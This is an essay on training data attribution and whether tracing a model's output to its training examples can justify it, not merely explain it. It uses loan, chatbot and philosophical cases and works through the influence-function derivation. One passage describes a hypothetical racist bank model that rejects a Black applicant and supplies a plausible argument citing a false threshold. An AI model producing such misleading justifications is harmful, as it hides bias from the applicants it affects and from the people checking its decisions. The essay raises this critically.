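# Can training data attribution justify an AI output, or only trace its causes?

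## What it means to trace an output to training data

Training data attribution, or attribution for short, is a family of methods for estimating how much each item in a machine-learning model's training data contributed to an output. The field took its present shape after 2017, when Koh and Liang adapted influence functions to neural networks. Influence functions are a statistical tool for estimating what would change if one data point were missing. *Traceprop* (2026) lists the tasks that now rely on attribution: debugging, pricing data, choosing training data, copyright and privacy analysis, and machine unlearning, which removes the effect of chosen data from a trained model.

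Many of these tasks only require knowing where an output came from. But someone who was refused a loan may also want to know whether the refusal was right, and it is unclear how much a list of training data could help with that. Philosophers distinguish reasons that explain why something happened from reasons that count in its favour, and a training example might supply the first kind without the second.

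### From training examples to a ranked list

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The output can be a number, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay a loan, or it can be a label or text. The output for a given input depends on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside the function. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions of them.

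Developers start from a collection of training examples instead of setting these parameters by hand. For a credit model, one example might be a past borrower's income and debts, along with whether they repaid or defaulted. For a language model, an example is a passage of text, and the task is to predict each piece of it from what came before.

The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the actual outcome, and high when it gave most of the probability to something else. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, showing which way and how steeply the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. During training, a program computes the gradient for a batch of examples, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch.

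By the end of training, every example has influenced the parameters, but the network contains no record of which example changed which parameters. The training program computes a gradient for each example and then, as *Traceprop* points out, discards it. Attribution methods try to recover the connection. They typically take in the training examples, the trained model and one output, and return a score for each example. Sorting the examples by score gives a ranked list, and the user usually looks only at the top.

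Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, describe three choices behind any such list: which behaviour of the model to trace, which units of data to trace it to (single examples, groups of examples, whole datasets or even individual words), and how to measure influence. The further a score is from zero, the stronger the influence. A positive score usually means that the example pushed the model towards the behaviour, and a negative score that it pushed the model away from it. The score describes an effect on the model's parameters, not whether the behaviour was correct. A mislabelled example can have a high positive score for a wrong output, and finding such examples is one of the main uses of the technique.

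Most researchers define a training example's influence by comparing a model trained with the example to one trained without it. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, define the score as the change in the loss on a test case when developers leave that example out of training. Retraining a model once for every example would take far too much computation, so most methods estimate the change. Researchers can now do this for fairly large models. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with eight billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text. Given a factual prompt, such as one asking which country Carleton College is in, their method can search all those passages for the ones with the highest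 estimated influence on the answer.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses training data attribution alongside the closely related methods of feature attribution, which scores the parts of the input, and component attribution, which scores the internal parts of the model. In a lending decision, feature attribution might point to the applicant's own debts, while data attribution points to other people whose records the developers used to build the model and whom the applicant has probably never met.

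### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores each applicant by finding ten comparable past borrowers in its files and taking the share who defaulted. It refuses the loan when the score is above 0.5. For one applicant, six of the ten defaulted, so her score is 0.6 and the lender refuses her. When she asks about the decision, the lender shows her the ten records behind the score.

This model is much simpler than a neural network. It stores its training examples and looks them up, whereas a network absorbs them into its parameters. The lender can therefore see which records produced the score without having to estimate. If the applicant is still dissatisfied after seeing them, a better attribution method would not help her.

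The lender may have given her at least four things. The records may be a cause of the refusal, meaning that different records would have led to a different decision. They may be an explanation, if they help her understand why the lender refused. They may be a justification, but only if they count in favour of refusing her as well as having led to the refusal. Or they may be grounds for a complaint, if one of the ten borrowers is a poor comparison or one of the defaults is a clerical error. Having one does not obviously mean having the others. For example, a record with a clerical error is as much a cause of the score as a correct one, and it is a better basis for a complaint.

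Official guidance already combines some of these. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations on how to explain decisions they make with AI. Its *What goes into an explanation?* gives the primary aim of such explanations as justifying a particular result to the person it affects. It then separates a "rationale explanation", which covers the reasons that led to a decision, from a "data explanation", which covers the data that went into it. The lender's ten records, which are individual training records behind a single decision, do not fit neatly under either heading. The ICO asks organisations for a general account of how they collected and checked their training data. When it refers to the data used in a specific decision, it means the input, which here would be the applicant's own details.

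A complaint needs a more specific basis than a wish for a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. This concerns a decision already made, whereas advice on how to get the loan next year is what researchers call recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes the two by what the applicant believes. Someone seeking recourse accepts that she would not have repaid and wants to know what to change, whereas someone contesting the refusal believes she would have repaid. She looks for evidence that should persuade the lender by the lender's own standards, such as incorrect information about her. It is much less clear whether information about ten other people could also be such evidence.

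### A chatbot's answer

The same question comes up for outputs that don't decide anything about a person. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data for OLMo, its family of language models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built for these models. In one example, the model states that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool highlights that phrase and shows training documents containing the same words.

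OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps those that are longer or use rarer words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the prompt and the answer. It searches 3.2 billion documents and takes about four and a half seconds on average. It doesn't estimate what the model would have produced without a given document, so it only marginally counts as attribution. Liu and colleagues rely on the heuristic that matching documents are likely to be influential, and they warn users against treating a match as a cause of the answer, as supporting evidence, or as a citation.

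The second warning is compatible with fact-checking, the first proposed use, if the tool is used only to find the document. The user then has to open it, check who published it and in what context the words appear, and decide whether it is reliable. This judgment is necessary because a false claim that many websites repeat would also produce plenty of matches.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, trace part of the confusion to the word "attribution", which two research communities use differently. Their running example is a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. A corroborative attribution names a source that supports the figure, which can be any source, even a book that the model's developers never used. A contributive attribution names training data that led the model to produce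 the figure. Similarly, a training example is influential if the output depends on it, and supporting if its content counts in favour of the output, whether or not it had any influence. The same example, such as an encyclopedia entry on the moon, could be both.

The evidence so far is against assuming that a training passage that influenced an answer usually also states the fact in it. Chang and colleagues found that their influence-based method was the best of those they compared at picking out passages that affected the model's answer, while an old keyword-search formula was better at picking out passages that state the fact. Some recent systems look for resemblance instead of influence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes data attribution for a model called Steerling as a search for training text similar to the output, because estimating the effect of removing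 an example was intractable at the model's scale. A user who sees a list of passages cannot tell from the list alone whether they were chosen because they influenced the output, state the fact, or resemble the output.

Anyone can check when the Space Needle was built, and the answer does not depend on the chatbot's training data. The loan refusal cannot be checked in a similar way, and this difference matters for justification. The applicant never got the money, so nobody will find out whether she would have repaid it, and the past borrowers are a large part of the evidence the lender has.

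### Who wants a trace, and what for

Developers have the clearest use for attribution. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with machine learning outside academia, in fields such as health care and human resources. None of them had heard of training data attribution. Once it was explained, the developers among them thought it could help with debugging, for instance by finding mislabelled records, while people who only used the systems tended to have little interest in training data or no time for it. In a follow-up survey, 31 developers chose what they would want to see when a bird-identification app or a credit-scoring app made a mistake. They could choose to see between one and ten training records, and they clearly preferred ten. These developers already knew the output was wrong and wanted to find the cause so they could repair the model, and the question of justification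 did not come up.

The best evidence on how people subject to a decision react to training records comes from an older study. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed 19 participants invented decisions with different styles of explanation. In one, a driver named Sarah does not qualify for the cheapest car insurance. The insurer's explanation describes a similar past customer, Claire, who drove about as much as Sarah and had an accident in the following year. Several participants objected to such reasoning. One pointed out that a past employee's poor performance could have had causes that would not apply to the next person. Another said of a past default, "We have no idea why John wasn't able to pay off the loan". The study measured whether people found decisions fair, not whether their objections were sound, but it suggests that at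 least some people treat a past case as an argument and look for the flaw in it.

Auditors care more about the conduct of whoever built or deployed the model than about any single output. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, suggest that governments could give qualified outside auditors the right to run attribution queries on a company's model. An auditor could then start from a suspicious output and find the data behind it without reading the entire training set. This might reveal, for example, that the company had used copyrighted work unlawfully.

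Rights holders want credit and, in many cases, money. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes a royalty scheme for AI-generated music that would assign the value of a new track to the training content that causally influenced it. Under this scheme, an older song only has to be a cause of the new one, not a reason for it. The scores must be accurate, however, and *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a method for image generators, advises caution in using its estimates to allocate compensation or assess infringement. Payment would also give contributors a motive to manipulate their own scores. According to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026), researchers have rarely considered such manipulation.

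Professionals who rely on a model's advice may come closest to wanting a justification. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who wants to see the training data behind a diagnosis to sanity-check it. To do that, the doctor needs to know which past cases influenced the model and also judge whether those cases resemble the patient's and were diagnosed correctly.

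Apart from developers, almost everyone on this list depends on someone else's cooperation. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) separates developers, who have the model and the details of its training, from external attributors, such as data providers, who are limited by what developers disclose. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that no leading laboratory published the training data of its most advanced models. The reasons they gave were competition, licences that forbid sharing, privacy, and fear of lawsuits. They thought laboratories might agree to name the source of a training example while withholding its text. A lender would have similar worries, since the ten records the applicant saw are other people's financial histories.

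## Causes, reasons and justifications

### Explanatory, motivating and normative reasons

A refused applicant who asks a lender for its reason could be asking for several things. An explanatory reason, in the broadest sense, is whatever explains why something happened. If a manager snaps at a colleague because he slept badly, his poor sleep is an explanatory reason for the outburst, although he never considered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mentions a use of the term that covers "effectively anything that features in the explanation of anything", so that rust can be the reason a bridge fell.

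A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on because it seems to them to favour the act. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who eats spinach because they believe it is a good source of iron. The belief is false, but it still moved the person to eat the spinach. A normative reason is a fact that really counts in favour of an act or a belief, whether or not anybody notices. The fact that vegetables are healthy is a normative reason to eat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes normative reasons, roughly, as those that a well-informed, impartial observer would judge to favour or justify an action.

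Cause, reason and justification are roles, and one consideration can play several of them. In an example from Alvarez (2008), someone eats more spinach because they need iron. The need counts in favour of eating spinach and also explains why they eat it. A training record that contributed to a model's refusal could likewise both count in favour of the refusal and explain it.

An explanatory reason may also explain very little to the person who hears it. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, imagine a bank that tells a refused applicant that the algorithm produced a "no". This is a true reason for the refusal, but she learns as little from it as a child does from "because I said so". In their account, a reason works as an explanation only if it bears on the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least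 roughly true. The lender's ten records explain more than a bare "no", but an applicant could still have no idea why those histories should decide her own case.

### Origins and evidence

Philosophers of science have long separated the origin of a claim from the evidence for it. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, how a scientist arrives at a theory, from the context of justification, how the scientist defends it to others. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream explains how he found the idea, but chemists accept the ring because of chemical evidence.

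The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from. Examples would be rejecting the benzene ring because Kekulé dreamt it, or accepting a chatbot's answer merely because somebody has traced it to the training data. But not every appeal to origins is a fallacy. If a friend tells you the time and you then learn that she read it off a stopped clock, you no longer have a reason to rely on her, even though she might be right. Philosophers call such a discovery a defeater.

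Wilfrid Sellars made a related point about knowledge in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He argued that saying someone knows something places that person in the "logical space of reasons", rather than describing an event in their mind. In this space, people justify, or can justify, what they say. An attribution score describes an event in training, the effect an example had on the model. If Sellars is right, more such descriptions will not justify an output until someone explains why the example bears on the question.

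In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson argued against the view, held by many philosophers in the 1950s, that reasons and causes are unrelated. Suppose a woman has two reasons to phone her uncle: he is ill, and she wants to borrow money from him. She may phone only for the money, even though she knows his illness is an equally good reason. According to Davidson, she acted for the money and not because of the illness if wanting the money is what caused her to call. If he is right, a reason that justifies an act can also be its cause, and the act's causal history shows which reason the person acted on.

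### Believing on the basis of a reason

The same issue comes up for beliefs. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have done exceptionally well in their papers and exams. Both believe they will get an A, Anna because of her results and Barry because he hopes it is true. Their evidence is equally good, but Anna's belief seems better founded than his.

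McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, gives the standard terms for this difference. Propositional justification is having good reasons to believe something, and doxastic justification is believing it on the basis of those reasons. Barry has only propositional justification. He lacks the basing relation, which holds between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it. Philosophers generally take this relation to be necessary but not sufficient for a justified belief (*The Epistemic Basing Relation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002).

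Anna's results helped to produce her belief, while Barry's played no part in producing his, so the natural way to explain the difference is causal. But causation cannot fully explain what it means for a belief to rest on a reason, because a reason can also cause a belief that does not rest on it, as Bondy (2017) points out in *Epistemic basing relation*. Bondy lists several rivals to the causal account. On one, a belief rests on a reason if the reason seems good to the believer. On another, it does so if the believer would tend to give up the belief on losing the reason. A further account looks at what people would say if asked to defend the belief.

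Much of this debate goes back to a case by Keith Lehrer. A lawyer comes to believe that his client is innocent because tarot cards suggest it. He then finds impeccable proof of innocence, which he would never have found, or been able to trust, without the cards. Some philosophers think that he now knows his client is innocent, although the cards sustain his belief. Defenders of the causal view tend to reply that someone who relies on tarot cards is still doing something badly wrong, even if he also has proof.

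If the causal view is right, a belief's causal history can be necessary but not sufficient for its justification. This is probably the best argument that attribution matters to justification at all. If a model's output is enough like a belief, then knowing which training examples produced it is relevant to judging whether it is justified. But Anna's belief is justified both because her results caused it and because they are good evidence that she will get an A, and a causal trace shows only that they caused it.

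### The central argument

These distinctions allow a short argument about what attribution can do:

1. Attribution reports that an output depends on a training example.
2. Justifying an output requires considerations that count in favour of it.
3. That an output depends on an example does not entail that the example counts in favour of it.

Therefore, attribution alone does not justify an output. The same argument applies to a decision, such as a refused loan.

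The kind of dependence involved in Premise 1 is disputed. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that the dependence is not causal, because a trained model is an abstract object, a mathematical function that particular computers carry out, and such objects do not cause anything. In a chapter for the same volume, Páez argues that the standard accounts of scientific explanation do not apply to deep neural networks as they would to a natural phenomenon.

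Buijsman still accepts that the function depends on the training data, in that different data would have produced a different function. For example, some facial recognition systems were much less accurate on people with darker skin because most of the faces in the training data were light-skinned, and the gap shrank considerably once developers made the data more representative. But mathematical dependence seems to run both ways. Someone who knew the starting parameters, the training procedure and the finished model exactly could probably work out the training data from them, yet nobody would say that the finished model explains the data. Buijsman answers that a program carries out its steps in a fixed order. The data has to exist before training begins, and altering an output afterwards does not change the data.

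Premise 1 is only about dependence, so it holds on either view. Buijsman's position matters more for the basing relation. If a reason has to cause whatever is based on it, and training data does not strictly cause anything in a model, then no output is based on its training data. One way to avoid this conclusion is to appeal to the physical training run on the developer's computers, which is causal even on Buijsman's view. Another is to define basing as counterfactual dependence, as do some of the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. Either seems adequate here.

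In practice, attribution methods may also estimate the dependence incorrectly. If they do, their scores don't provide even an explanatory reason, which makes the conclusion easier to accept.

Premise 2 can accommodate the objection that a model's track record can justify believing its answers. If a model has been right 99 times out of 100, a user seems entitled to believe its next answer without knowing anything about the subject. Reliabilists generalise this idea, holding that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. This fits premise 2 because a good track record is itself a consideration in favour of believing the answer, even though it concerns the process and not the subject matter. A list of influential examples doesn't provide that consideration, since it doesn't show how often the model has been right.

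A different challenge comes from a weaker sense of "justifying". In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) uses "justifying explanation" for one that merely purports to justify a decision. It gives someone who already knows the field what they need to judge the decision. In one example, a network classifies a tumour as malignant, and the explanation points to similar tumours that the network learned to recognise as malignant. A doctor can then judge whether the comparison is a good one. Attribution might well provide justifying explanations in this sense. The considerations that premise 2 requires would then come from the doctor's knowledge of tumours.

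Premise 3 is about entailment, so a single counterexample is enough to establish it. A default that is only a clerical error is one, since it can tip a decision towards refusal without being a reason to refuse. Defenders of attribution might answer that entailment is too high a bar, and that dependence could still make support likely, as smoke makes fire likely. Whether it does is an empirical question. Chang and colleagues found that the best method for locating influential passages was not the best for locating passages that state the fact, which gives some reason to doubt that dependence makes support likely for language models' factual answers.

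The lender's ten records are a more favourable case, because a default raises the score for the same reason that it counts as evidence. But their support depends on the claim that these borrowers are comparable to the applicant, which the lender has to defend by means other than attribution. Attribution alone does not justify an output, but it could be part of a justification once somebody adds the missing claim.

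### Influence without support, and support without influence

If influence and support are independent, a training example can have both, only one, or neither. The table below gives an example of each combination for a chatbot that states the moon's diameter and for the lender. The lender examples assume that the eleventh-closest borrower in its files repaid. Removing any one of the six recorded defaulters among the ten closest would bring this borrower into the ten and lower the score from 0.6 to 0.5, which is just low enough for the applicant to get her loan.

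| | The chatbot answers "3,475 kilometres" | The lender refuses the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Influential and supporting | An encyclopedia entry from which the model learned the figure | A comparable borrower among the ten who defaulted |
| Influential but not supporting | A table of other planets' moons, which led the model to answer in kilometres | A borrower among the ten who repaid, but whom a clerk recorded as a defaulter |
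| Supporting but not influential | A lunar survey that gives the radius as half that figure, but made no difference to the answer | A comparable defaulter who was only the twelfth closest |
| Neither | A recipe for bread | A much richer borrower, far from the closest ten, who repaid |

An accurate attribution method would pick out the examples in the top two rows but could not distinguish one row from the other. The wrongly recorded default, like the iron in spinach, looks like a reason but is not one. An influential example can even count against the output. Of the ten borrowers, the four who repaid also shaped the score, and they are evidence that the applicant would repay too.

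Suppose the lender discovers the clerk's mistake and tries to defend the old refusal by citing the twelfth borrower. Much like Barry, it would have a reason that it did not act on. The twelfth borrower is relevant to whether refusing the applicant was the right decision, but it is hard to see how a record that played no part in the refusal could help her judge whether the lender treated her properly at the time.

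### The right example by the wrong route

Even an example in the top row of the table, which both influenced the output and supports it, may not settle the matter. Davidson described the problem in a later essay, "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His want and his belief would have been reasons for letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he did not let go *for* those reasons. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an act in the right way, but he despaired of saying exactly what that way is.

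A close parallel is a well-known image classifier, discussed by Zerilli, that was trained to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the picture, because the wolves in its training photographs generally stood in snow. Suppose this network correctly labels a new photograph of a wolf in snow. A training photograph of a wolf may have influenced the label, and the animal in it may look very like the new one. That resemblance would support the label, but the training photograph influenced the label because of its snow.

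With text, the irrelevant route could be the format. Suppose the encyclopedia entry on the moon lists its facts in a box, each with a label, a number and a unit. The model learns this layout from the entry but learns the figure of 3,475 from a joke on a web forum. Without the entry, the model would have given a vague answer in words, so an accurate attribution method would give the entry a high score. A user who opens the entry will find the right figure there and naturally conclude that the model got it from the entry.

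The leave-one-out effect cannot reveal this mistake, because deleting the entry removes both its figure and its layout. A developer would have to change the entry instead, for instance by replacing the figure with 3,900, leaving the layout alone and retraining the model. If the model still outputs 3,475, its answer did not depend on the figure in the entry. This test resembles the interventionist account of causation, in which one tests for a cause by changing one thing and observing what follows. McCain applies that account to the basing relation.

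If the answer does change to 3,900, it depends on the entry's content, and the causal chain is no longer deviant in the way described. But the model has then repeated a false figure as readily as a true one. A person who believed whatever they last read would not be treating it as evidence, and it is not clear that the model is.

### Whether a model has reasons

The comparison with Anna and Barry assumes that a model can have reasons in something like the way a person can. Zerilli thinks it is useful to talk as if neural networks have reasons, without claiming that they literally believe anything. This applies Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules than by studying its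 circuits.

The argument relies on a comparison with people. To judge whether a council was justified in banning tall buildings, people ask for the two or three considerations that mattered to most councillors, not for scans of their brains. Zerilli sees no reason, in general, to demand more from a machine that does a human's job. A brief explanation is often enough for judging a decision if it lets people predict the system's behaviour. A risk-scoring tool might behave as if it followed the rule that offenders over 21 whose offence is rated above 8 out of 10 are high-risk. Anyone told this rule could predict many of the tool's scores and object to it.

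Baum and colleagues examine who bears responsibility for a decision. They imagine a manager, Herbert, who thinks an applicant named April belongs among the top three candidates, while a hiring system leaves her out. Without the system's reasons, Herbert cannot tell whether it has detected something he missed or is biased against her, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. He needs to know whether he and the system differ on the facts or on what those facts are reasons for. For instance, both may have information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as a reason against hiring April, whereas Herbert, who is unscrupulous, takes it as a sign of useful family connections.

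For Baum and colleagues, a system's motivating reason is a piece of information that plays a certain role in producing its recommendation, whether or not the system is aware of it. Training examples do not obviously meet even this fairly undemanding definition. The information Baum and colleagues have in mind is in the input, such as April's degree or her work experience. The training examples explain why the system treats a degree from Yale as a point in someone's favour. They are more like the lessons from which a person learned what to look for than the considerations the person has in mind when deciding. Zerilli's account has a similar structure, since most of a network's "beliefs" are generalisations acquired in training. The tumour case is an exception, because its explanation cites the earlier tumours themselves.

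Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that explainable AI does not give a model's reasons on either of two accounts of motivating reasons. If such reasons are causes or dispositions, it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could amount to taking something to count in favour of a decision. If they are a matter of interpretation, giving them means showing what made the decision seem good from the decision-maker's own perspective, and a model has no recognisable concerns that would give it such a perspective. Graff prefers to speak of causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on a system too much.

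*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* challenges the comparison with people more directly, pointing out that people who give a reason for a decision often then regulate their behaviour to fit that reason. A councillor who says she voted to protect the parks has made it harder for herself to vote against them next month. Explaining a model's output does not constrain its later outputs in this way.

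Whether AI systems have reasons of their own is still disputed. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be fitting to explain outputs by a system's own practical reasons. They start from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) applies a formal theory of reasons to neural networks. Graff seems right that nothing in a credit model resembles taking a fact to favour a refusal, at least in any sense that goes beyond prediction. But the central argument does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Any motivating reasons that models have can be mistaken, as the spinach eater's was, and if models have none, a justification has to come from the people who use them.

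### Justifying a decision without tracing it

In 2026, the philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued that people who demand transparency from algorithms would do better to demand justifiability. Transparency is openness about how an algorithm reached its result. In its fullest form, it includes being able to see how adding a single training example would change the algorithm, so attribution is a kind of transparency in their sense. Justifiability is an algorithm's ability to help people understand why a decision is correct, if it is correct. They imagine a system in which a black-box model makes a recommendation and another model then composes an argument for it. The argument need not match how the black box arrived at the recommendation.

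The main example is a patient, Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy it. His doctor, Susan, has overlooked this and leans towards chemotherapy. The AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which happens to correlate with the things that make palliative care right for him. If Dave saw only how the system worked, he would learn that his ethnicity played a part, and he might reject a recommendation that suits him. Susan would see what she had missed if she were given an argument based on how much food matters to Dave.

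In terms of the basing relation, the black box's output was not based on this argument, just as Barry did not rely on his exam results. Muralidharan and Savulescu accept this because they think the reasoning of the person who decides is what matters. If Susan chooses palliative care because of what food means to Dave, her decision rests on a good reason, regardless of how the machine produced its output. They similarly argue that justifiability does at least as well as transparency for fair procedure, planning how to get a better result, challenging decisions and trust.

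Such a system composes an argument whether or not its recommendation is correct, so it may persuade people to accept a wrong one. Muralidharan and Savulescu describe how this could happen at a bank. A racist model rejects Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680. The accompanying argument relies on a threshold of 720, but the threshold for similar white applicants is 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who sees one case at a time finds nothing wrong with any of the arguments.

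They have several replies. Whether an argument justifies a decision depends on whether it is sound, and people's difficulty judging soundness is a separate problem. Developers can make a system reliable as well as justifiable, which would reduce the number of bogus arguments. People are also better at finding mistakes in others' reasoning than at reasoning soundly themselves, which is why journals use peer review. In Sam's case, regular audits comparing the arguments across many cases would reveal the two thresholds.

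The appeal to peer review is not entirely convincing. Even if finding mistakes is easier than avoiding them, a busy doctor or banker may not find enough of them, especially when every recommendation comes with a fluent argument. Muralidharan and Savulescu also want auditors to have access to the training data, so information about the data still has a role in checking the system, even if it has none in justifying a particular decision.

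Their view also fits Dave's case better than the loan applicant's. Dave's attachment to food is a fact about him that Susan can confirm by asking, but nobody can confirm by asking whether the applicant would have repaid. A model's argument for refusing her would therefore probably have to cite records like the lender's ten to be a good one.

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* but pay more attention to the recipient. They define an explanation as a description of how a decision was made, and a justification as a set of reasons that aims to make the decision acceptable. They build on Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who makes a claim takes on a duty to defend it with reasons if challenged, and on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who studied how arguments persuade an audience. Their case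 study is university admissions in France.

One example is a credit model whose average output is 0.4. For one applicant, the explanation adds 0.2 for a low income and 0.3 for two recent defaults, and subtracts 0.1 for a stable job. The total is 0.8, which is over the bank's limit, so the bank refuses the loan. The explanation accounts for the whole score, but it doesn't justify counting a low income so heavily or setting the limit where the bank did. Training data attribution would trace these weights to the past borrowers from whom the model learned them, but the applicant could still ask why those borrowers should count against her.

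Acceptance can be an unreliable test of a justification. An applicant might accept a poor argument because it sounds expert, or reject a good one because she badly needs the money. Tajouri and colleagues discuss a stricter standard from the accountability literature, under which a justification must be one that all members of a democratic society could reasonably accept. To meet it, the lender would have to defend its ten records and also a principle, presumably that it may judge people by how similar borrowers behaved. Several participants in Binns and colleagues' study objected to this kind of reasoning.

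## What an attribution score measures

An applicant who objects to one of the lender's ten records may want to know how much that record mattered. Researchers usually define this as the leave-one-out effect, the change in an output when the developer retrains the model without one training example. For a credit score, this is the score without the example minus the score with it, so a negative effect means the example raised the score.

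The effect of deleting an example depends on the training procedure as well as on the example. If the lender deletes a defaulter and searches its files again, the eleventh-closest borrower moves into the ten and the applicant gets her loan. If the lender instead picks the ten borrowers once and fits a score to those who remain, deleting a defaulter leaves five defaulters among nine borrowers, and the score is 5/9, or about 0.556. The second procedure is closer to how a neural network learns, because training does not replace a deleted example.

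The lender can do this sum by hand, whereas developers of large neural networks have to estimate the effect without retraining.

### The influence function

The influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model alone. It comes from robust statistics, the study of how far a few unusual data points can distort an estimate. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, trace the function to a 1974 article by the statistician Frank Hampel. Statisticians first applied such tools to very small problems, including one with 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical for neural networks.

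Write L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z when the model's parameters are θ. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/n) × (L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ))

An example is either in the training set or not, and calculus needs something that can change gradually. The derivation therefore starts by turning down the weight of one example, z, by an amount ε:

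θ(ε) = the parameters that minimise J(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

θ(0) is the trained model. Setting ε to 1/n cancels z's contribution to the average, so θ(1/n) is the model that retraining without z would produce.

The next step is to find how fast the parameters move as ε grows. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every value of ε:

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Here ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. The implicit function theorem, a standard result in calculus, covers equations like this one, in which one quantity fixes another without giving a formula for it. Under certain conditions, the solution θ(ε) changes smoothly with ε, and differentiating the equation gives its slope. The main condition is that one can invert the Hessian, H, the table of second derivatives of J. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives H θ′(0) = ∇L(z, θ), and therefore:

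θ′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Finally, the change in the parameters has to carry over to the output, f. By the chain rule, the slope of the output is the gradient of f multiplied by θ′(0). Removing z means moving ε from 0 to 1/n, so if the slope stays roughly constant over that distance:

f without z − f with z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The ᵀ means that one multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.

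The factor ∇L(z, θ) describes how strongly the example would still change the parameters at the end of training. If the model already fits the example almost perfectly, this factor is close to zero and removing the example changes little. Koh and Liang point out that examples with a high loss have more influence, so outliers can dominate. The factor ∇f(θ) describes how much each parameter affects this particular output. An example may strongly affect parameters that have nothing to do with the applicant's score.

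The Hessian measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. In steep directions, a small move makes the model much worse on the training data as a whole. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other examples. Because the formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, it shrinks an example's effect on the parameters in steep directions. It gives more weight to flat directions, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

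One of Koh and Liang's experiments shows how large scores can be when little else in the training data counteracts an example's effect. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. They first removed 20 young children who had not returned. Only four young children remained, three of whom had returned, and hardly any other patients in the data could correct what the model learned from those four. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. For one of these errors, the four children's scores were 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients.

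In practice, f is often the loss on a test case, and researchers call a training example "helpful" if removing it would raise that loss. The word can mislead because the loss is measured against whatever label the user supplies, so an example can be "helpful" for predicting a wrong answer.

For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian would have a billion billion entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang use an iterative method to approximate the product of H⁻¹ and ∇f(θ) without writing out the Hessian. They do this once for each output, then combine the result with the gradient of each training example.

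### A score that moves and a decision that does not

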